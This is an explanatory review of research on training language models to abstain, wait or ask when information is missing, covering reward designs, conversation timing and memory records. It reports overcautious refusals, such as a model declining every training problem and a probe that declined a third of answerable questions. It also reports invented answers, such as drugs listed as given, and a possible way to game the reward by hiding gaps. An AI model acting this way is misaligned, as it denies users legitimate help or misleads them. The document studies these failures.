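A form can presuppose an answer just as a question can. The heading "medications administered" suggests that drugs will be listed below it, and a box labelled "annual rent" suggests a number. In its summaries of hospital calls, GPT-4o listed drugs as given when a doctor only had them ready. Fixed headings may have led to this error, but Wrenn and colleagues didn't compare these summaries with free-text ones.

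Models also fill gaps when there is no form, as they often did with the missing findings in the medical scores. A form may therefore strengthen an existing tendency rather than create a new one.

The early stopping in Liu and colleagues' experiment is a rough test of this idea. Without the warning, it made the models give a final answer after the probe had indicated that information was missing. Abstentions rose because fewer models ran on without a conclusion, but invented answers also rose, from 17% to 30% for Qwen3-8B. Demanding an immediate answer can evidently lead models to invent more answers, even when they are allowed to say "I don't know".

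A maths prompt is still quite different from a hospital form. Aggarwal's small trained model is a closer comparison, because in some runs it stopped declining unanswerable questions when it had to write only a decision and a probability. But that format removed the model's reasoning as well as restricting its answer, so either change could explain the result. Researchers could test the effect of the headings directly by giving GPT-4o the same hospital calls with an extra heading for drugs that are "ready or under discussion", and counting how many of those drugs it still lists as given.

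## What makes models wait, and what does it cost?

Developers can get a model to wait by training it to hold back, changing when it answers in a conversation, adding a rule that stops it before it answers, or having it keep a record of what is still unresolved. Any of these methods can also make the model decline questions it could answer or ask unnecessary ones.

### Training a model to stop when it notices a gap

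Reasoning models often notice early that information is missing but continue anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that models identified the missing information in an unanswerable question within about the first quarter of their written reasoning.

The researchers also gave people the same kinds of questions, after warning them that some had no definite answer. The 83 participants who passed an attention check recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

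The researchers then trained four small reasoning models with a reward they call SURE. Let *acc* be 1 if the final reply is right and 0 if it is wrong, where the right reply to an unanswerable question is to abstain. Let *n* be the number of sentences in the model's reasoning, and *k* the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. The reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

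Suppose a model notices in its 10th sentence that a number is missing, writes 40 sentences in all and then abstains. It earns 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it had stopped after 12 sentences, it would have earned about 0.92. If it had written all 40 and then guessed, it would have earned only 0.125.

The last term is zero if the reasoning never mentions a gap, so a wrong guess then earns 0.5. A model could therefore raise its score by not mentioning missing information or by mentioning it later. The trained models instead mentioned the gap at about the same point as before training, or earlier, and wrote less afterwards.

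About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. They came from AbstentionBench and from school maths problems with one value removed. The prompt also told the models that information might be missing and that they should abstain as soon as they noticed this. After training, the models abstained on 17.5 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions on average, although the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

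The researchers compared SURE with two simpler rewards, one for correctness alone and one that also penalised long reasoning. The table shows the average results for the three smallest models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises.

| Training | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 72% |
| SURE | 77% | 72% |
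| Correctness only | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness and length penalty | 84% | 64% |

SURE raised abstention the least, but it was the only reward that didn't reduce accuracy. Compared with SURE, rewarding correctness alone raised scores by 8 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by 3 on answerable ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, rewarding correctness alone is better only when more than about 27% of questions are unanswerable, and an office assistant probably gets far fewer than that.

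### Giving partial credit for declining

SURE requires training questions labelled as unanswerable. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, used only maths problems with answers and left the models to learn which ones they couldn't solve. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" earned *c*, a value between 0 and 1. A model does best under this rule by declining whenever its chance of being right is below *c*.

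Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed with this scoring. In one test, a program could either solve a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. When retreating earned 0.4 points, the program soon retreated every time, but at 0.1 it stopped retreating. Similarly, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up declining every maths problem in its training.

Arora and colleagues attribute this to the training method, in which the model learns from differences between its own attempts. Once the model declines almost every time, it produces hardly any successes to reinforce, and the corrections become too small to change its behaviour.

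They therefore trained the model to maximise a different quantity. With p_S as the chance of success on a problem and p_E as the chance of error, it is

(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

If a model always declines, p_S is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the training keeps favouring attempts at a solution. The second term worsens as errors become more likely. With this method and the same *c* of 0.4, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 21% of the training problems and declined 58%.

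The researchers also trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on five values of *c* at once. They paired each value with a sentence in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". A user could then choose how cautious the model should be.

On AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the most cautious prompt reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The share of problems the model declined must therefore have risen by about 73 points, with roughly one right answer lost for every 24 extra refusals. The loss was small partly because the problems were so hard that the model had been getting about four in five wrong, so it had few right answers to lose.

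The results were weaker on AbstentionBench, which the researchers used to test whether the caution carried over to other subjects. The model's average F1 for abstention rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic prompt to 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0.59. Even 0.68 is a modest result, because 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable and a model that declined everything would have scored about 0.62 on the whole set. This comparison is rough, since the published scores are averages over 20 datasets.

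The training also does not reward the model for distinguishing a problem that is too hard for it from a question that nobody can answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it answers "I don't know" to both. Abstain-R1, which also rewards an explanation after a refusal, is closer to what the employee needs.

### Waiting as a move in a game

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper on a six-by-six board with six hidden mines. The model won if it revealed every safe square within 12 turns and lost if it revealed a mine. If it ran out of turns without doing either, it earned partial credit. It could pass a turn by choosing a square that was already revealed.

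| Credit for surviving | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |

Greater caution doesn't always reduce success. With credit of 0.5, the model lost less often and won more often. The researchers suspect that it learned to reach safer positions, from which it was easier to win.

When surviving earned no credit, the losses were concentrated late in the game. By then, a safe move that didn't lead to a win earned nothing, while a risky move might still win. An agent that gets credit only for finished tasks could have a similar incentive to guess at a pending result as its deadline approaches. But unlike a Minesweeper player, who learns nothing by passing a turn, the agent can find out which office the board chose by waiting until Friday.

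### Early answers in a conversation

Sometimes the missing information arrives a few messages later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied how models cope with this. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

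In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too early will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

The models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the original in one message. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

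Laban and Hayashi also compared conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. They could do this only for code and maths, because models nearly always answered immediately in the other tasks.

| First attempt at an answer | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

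The researchers think early answers contain assumptions that later conflict with what the user says. But the table doesn't prove that waiting raises scores, since models may wait more often on problems that are easier for them. The pattern also didn't hold for OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-R1, which scored lower when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the fifth before it. A better test would assign the time of the first answer at random.

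An experiment with reminders gives some support to the researchers' explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the information arrived in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the score to 65.3, and repeating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6. When the model received all the same pieces in a new conversation, it scored 90.9. It had all the information in the last two cases, so the difference between them probably comes from the earlier exchange, including the model's own wrong answers.

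Laban and Hayashi recommend starting a new conversation when one has gone wrong. Their advice may also apply in the office. If the assistant invented a rent of £42,000 on Tuesday and the board chooses Bristol on Thursday, the invented figure could still cause errors in a draft the employee requests in the same conversation on Friday, even though the real outcome is known by then. The experiment did not test this directly, since the simulated user had all the information from the start and nothing was pending.

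### Asking until the answer is determined

A model that lacks information can ask for it, but then it has to judge when it knows enough to answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with problems in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of these problems, the model could ask for one fact per turn and chose when to answer.

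The researchers checked whether the facts it had gathered made the answer determinable, which separates well-founded answers from lucky guesses.

The table shows results for logic problems in which three facts were missing and the answer was either true or false. The software that supplied the facts chose truthful replies that delayed the solution for as long as possible.

| Model | Gathered enough facts | Answered correctly | Kept asking after it had enough | Average number of questions |
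|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 79.0% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5% | 61.8% | 23.3% | 3.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly far more often than it had enough facts to answer, so at least 27% of its answers must have been right without sufficient grounds. For example, a model might give a rent of £42,000 that the board happens to confirm two days later. An ordinary accuracy score would count these answers as successes.

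GPT-5 almost always gathered enough information, but it usually kept asking questions afterwards. Accuracy doesn't measure this drawback of waiting either. A user might not mind one extra question about a logic puzzle, but an extra medical test takes time and may be unpleasant. Huang and colleagues note that their study treats all questions as equally burdensome.

However, models can be cautious without asking needless questions. On a set of maths problems with four missing values, GPT-5 mini always gathered enough facts and never asked for more than it needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped too early in the logic problems, but it gathered enough facts in 91% of the hardest problems about the stable states of gene networks and asked too many questions in only 18% of them.

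The models' failures seldom came from thinking that nothing was missing. In a separate test on the logic problems, they made that mistake less than 1% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the correct number only slightly improved their choice of which facts to ask for.

Spreading questions over several turns had mixed effects. In logic and biology, models usually gathered more of the information they needed when they had more turns. Spacing out the same number of questions often worked better than asking them all at once, presumably because each reply could guide the next question. But in some maths problems, a limit of one question per turn led models to give up and guess. With four values missing, gpt-oss-120B at its medium reasoning setting gathered enough information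 in only 60% of cases and gave the right answer in 32%.

In every problem with a fixed list of missing facts, the model could get what it needed by asking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some gaps cannot be filled with any available evidence. The board's choice is one of these gaps until Thursday, so a model that had learned only to ask or answer would have no suitable response.

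### Stopping rules at the time of answering

A developer can also add a rule that decides whether the model's answer reaches the user. A common version asks the model how confident it is and withholds the answer if the figure is too low. Arora and colleagues compared their method with a rule of this kind. They first trained models to report a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with the reward

r = y − (y − q)²

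where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with the same confidence but only −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1, so the model loses least by admitting its doubts.

At the same error rate, the models with this rule solved fewer maths problems than those that learned to decline directly. One reason may be that the reward combines two goals. On AIME, the larger model's confidence figures generally improved throughout training, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The smaller model used only three confidence values on the training problems (0, 0.1 and 0.2), so the researchers had few thresholds to choose from.

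Like a scoring penalty, a confidence threshold discourages weak guesses but still lets a confident forecast through as a fact.

Liu and colleagues' probe, which interrupts the reasoning when a problem seems unanswerable, lowered accuracy only slightly in their own tests. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports a much larger drop with the same method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using 1,000 questions from AbstentionBench and school maths.

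| Version | Abstention accuracy | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 79.4% | Not reported |
| With the probe | 79.2% | 33.3% |
| After SURE training | 83.4% | 18.4% |

The probe made no real difference to abstention accuracy, and the model declined a third of the questions it should have answered. The prompt already included an instruction to stop when information was missing, so the probe may have had little to add. The researchers were also testing a rival to their own method. There is no figure for the unaltered model, so how many of those refusals the probe caused is unknown.

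The 18.4% for SURE is still high. The small average loss of accuracy reported for SURE is relative to each model's own starting point, so a model that already declined too many answerable questions could keep declining them without losing accuracy.

### Records that show what is still open

Plans can stay undecided for weeks after the conversation in which the user first mentions them. In the AgentMemGate example, the assistant stored "maybe moving to Seattle" as the user's current city. Recording each plan's status in a separate field could help prevent this.

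Suppose a user who lives in Manchester writes on 3 November, "I'm thinking of moving to Lisbon." The assistant could store the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current city | Manchester |
| Plan | Move to Lisbon |
| Status | Under consideration |
| Source | User's message, 3 November: "thinking of moving to Lisbon" |
| Date of the move | Not stated |

On 3 December, the user asks, "Where will I be living in January?" A good reply would be "I don't know whether you've decided. A month ago you were living in Manchester and thinking of moving to Lisbon. Is that still the plan?" The user might have decided to go, dropped the idea or not thought about it since, so a month of silence isn't a reason to change the status of the move.

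A new message can justify updating the entry about the move. "We've decided to go in March" would change the status to "decided", but the current city would remain Manchester. "We arrived last week" would change the status to "done" and the city to Lisbon. "We're staying here after all" would change the status to "cancelled", and the assistant should keep that entry so that it doesn't mistake the old message for a current plan.

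The assistant also needs a rule for presuppositions. People often ask questions like "What paperwork will I need when I move to Lisbon?" to help them decide whether to move, even though the wording implies that they will. The assistant should explain the paperwork without changing the move's status to "decided".

This record is only a design, and its weak point is that a language model would have to choose the status from the user's words. A model that misread "thinking of moving" as "moving" would store the wrong status, and the mistake might be harder to notice because the entry looks definite. Keeping the user's exact words and the date beside the status would at least allow a later check.

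The design could also make the assistant ask too many questions. If the user asks for a dentist near home, the assistant could suggest one in Manchester and mention the city. Asking about Lisbon before every restaurant booking would be irritating. To test the design fairly, researchers would ask the assistant the same questions before the decision, after it, after the move and after a cancellation, and count both the outcomes it invents and the needless questions it asks.

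### Comparing the costs

These remedies can't be ranked from the published figures, because the researchers measured different drawbacks. Arora and colleagues counted lost right answers, Huang and colleagues counted unnecessary questions, and only the comparison of SURE with the probe reports over-abstention directly. Laban and Hayashi did not test a way of making models wait, so their results can't show the drawbacks of waiting.

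Earlier experiments suggest that a remedy's side effects depend on how precisely it targets the missing information. The prompt that stopped Llama-3.1 from treating unfinished events as finished also stopped it from inferring that athletes who were running had run. By contrast, Yamin and colleagues' two-model system checks for one specific kind of missing information and was the most accurate option for most of the models they tested.

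None of these experiments gave a model a message about a pending decision and then asked for the outcome. Both training studies touch on the subject because AbstentionBench includes some questions about future events, but they mostly deal with missing information and problems that are too hard. Aggarwal's small model comes closer because it learned to decline questions that can't be answered yet, although it often requested a useless search instead.

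A developer could adapt SURE by expanding its training questions with pairs of messages, one from before a decision and one from after it. The reward would also need to change, because it currently treats all abstentions as equally correct, so "I don't know" would get the same reward as a reply that gives both rents and the date of the vote.
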